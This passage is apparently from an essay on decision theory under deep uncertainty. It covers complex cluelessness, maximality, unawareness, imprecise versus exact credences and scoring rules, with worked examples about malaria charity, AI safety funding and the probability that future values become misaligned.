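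Mogensen uses complex cluelessness to question one of the most widely accepted recommendations in effective altruism, which is to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation rather than the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a critically ill child's wish, while the Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500. But saving lives may affect the size of the population, which could affect the environment, the pace of invention and the risk of extinction. We don't know whether the population would rise or fall, since parents may have fewer children when more survive. We also don't know whether a larger or smaller population would be better. Because the future could be so large, a minuscule change in the risk of extinction could matter more than the child's life.

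Under maximality, you may donate to Make-A-Wish if doing so comes out better overall on even one reasonable probability function. Mogensen expects similar results for projects that aim directly at the far future, because we have no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims.

He is inclined to believe the usual recommendations are right, but he can't find a theory of decision-making that supports them without understating how uncertain we are. He also admits that his argument relies largely on an intuition that our credences should be very spread out. Maximality itself is flawed because it can permit an option that is never the best. Suppose one policy gains 10 units if values turn out sound, another gains 10 if they don't, and a third always gains 1. If your probability that values turn out sound ranges from 10% to 90%, maximality permits the third policy, although one of the other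 two is better at every probability in that range.

Greaves notes that everyday decisions, such as which job to take or whether to have children, have the same structure as cases of complex cluelessness. Most people make them without feeling paralysed, so perhaps donors shouldn't either. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because someone who picks the wrong job can find out and change it, but nobody will get that kind of feedback from the far future.

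Greaves and MacAskill, who defend the view that our effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today, respond more directly. Funding for AI safety research is meant to make AI safer, and they think it too pessimistic to insist that it is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They grant that the numbers in such estimates are somewhat arbitrary, but think that some are unreasonable. If we expected only 100 trillion future people, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and thought that $1 billion could remove only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives, compared with 0.025 if spent on malaria nets. They think this combination of numbers is unreasonable as an exact view. They also doubt, with less confidence, that a reasonable person would include it even as one of a set of views.

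Their reply works better for preventing a particular catastrophe than for improving values. People generally agree about what it would mean for an asteroid to miss the Earth, but someone who successfully promotes her moral views may be spreading an error that later people will need to correct.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Should you go with your best guess* (2025) that it can often be rational to have indeterminate beliefs instead of acting on a best guess. He thinks accepting this makes cluelessness much more compelling. His other work that year concerns *unawareness*, the problem that some of the most important possibilities may never have occurred to us, so we can't give them probabilities. If those possibilities could outweigh everything we can foresee, an impartial altruist may have no justification for preferring one action to another.

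*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that Mogensen makes his case too easy to criticize by leaving out possibilities such as unknown crucial considerations. These are facts or arguments that would overturn our priorities if we discovered them.

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate unawareness with someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. He might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would probably never have considered the benefits of speeding up science. He could have assigned careful probabilities to every possibility he knew about and still missed the most important one.

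Defenders of a single number reply that we can add a catch-all category for possibilities we haven't thought of, and that a decision can be reasonable given what you know even if learning more would change it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that at least one of the moral errors on her list will make values misaligned. If none of them does, she gives a 25% chance that some unlisted error will. Her total is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. But she has little basis for choosing 25%. Figures from 5% to 80% would give totals from 62% to 92%. Unlisted ways of correcting errors could also lower the total.

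To choose between actions, she also has to know whether the unforeseen effects of each are more likely to be good or bad. If she has no reason to expect either, she could treat them as cancelling out, like the effects of helping the old lady. Anyone who accepts DiGiovanni's conclusion has to deny that they cancel. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, an EA Forum post that introduces Elga's paper of the same title, rejects the unawareness argument because the argument depends on imprecise probabilities. Someone with exact credences can always calculate which action has the highest expected value, but the medieval Christian could have done this too, and he might have concluded that he should support a crusade.

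### When the level matters and when the difference does

A funder evaluating an attempt to improve future values needs to know how much it would *change* the probability of misalignment. Tarsney stresses that the relevant quantity in his model is a difference between two probabilities, which can be negative. Suppose misalignment would lose 1,000 units of value, and a campaign reduces its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The campaign is worth 1 unit whether the probability falls from 95% to 94.9% or from 40% to 39.9%. A funder choosing between two such campaigns can therefore compare them without settling on 70%.

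On the other hand, knowing that the probability is exactly 70% won't help her judge a campaign that could either lower it by 0.3 percentage points or raise it by 0.1. Complex cluelessness is mostly about how an action would change the probability, so it can leave her without a verdict even if she has no doubts about the overall probability of misalignment.

The overall probability matters again if a campaign's effect depends on it. A campaign that removes 1% of the risk lowers the probability of misalignment by 0.4 percentage points if that probability starts at 40%, and by 0.95 points if it starts at 95%. A campaign that cuts the odds of misalignment by 1% instead lowers the probability by about 0.24 points from 40%, but only 0.05 from 95%. So a funder whose range is 40–95% also needs to know how the campaign reduces the risk.

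Some choices require the overall probability because their benefits depend on how values turn out. The programme with the 50% threshold was one example. Another is a fund that people thousands of years from now could spend however they liked, which is a much better idea if they are likely to have sound values. Anyone deciding whether to lock in today's values would also need to know how likely later values are to be worse.

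Some people dislike unknown odds and might reject a campaign because its effect is very uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill think this confuses uncertainty about the difference you make with uncertainty about how the world will go. Suppose you will win $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn that contains an unknown mix of red and black balls. Someone then offers you another $100 if the same ball is black. You don't know how likely the second offer is to make a difference, but accepting it guarantees you $100. They argue that an altruist who dislikes unknown odds should likewise care about how the world goes overall, though they also consider the dislike irrational.

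### What "70%" tells people

If a forecaster says only that misalignment is "likely", she might mean 55% or 95%. A funder whose programme is worthwhile only if the probability is above 80% needs to know which. If she says 70%, readers also know that she gives aligned values a 30% chance, and they can check whether this fits her other estimates.

An exact number is also easier to score. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone whose credence is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if she reports it honestly and 0.25 if she reports 50% or 90%, so honesty is her best strategy. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a proof that no scoring rule can make honesty strictly the best strategy for imprecise probabilities. Exact numbers therefore have an advantage on questions that someone will score, such as whether a government will pass a law protecting digital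 minds within ten years.

Giving a single number risks what the philosopher Mark Kaplan calls "the sin of false precision". Suppose a biased coin has landed heads in 700 of 1,000 tosses. Your credence in heads on the next toss should be about 70%, and even ten tails in a row should lower it only to about 69%. But one persuasive argument could raise your estimate of the chance that people follow good AI advice from 20% to 40%, which cuts the probability of misalignment from 70% to 53% in the calculation based on AI advice and other routes to sound values.

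People can't tell from the number alone which kind of 70% they are hearing. Bentham's Bulldog warns his readers a little by writing "maybe 70%", but he could also say which arguments would move his estimate and how far. He could do this without adopting a range. Someone who is torn equally between an argument for 50% and an argument for 90% has an exact credence of 70%, and can describe both arguments.
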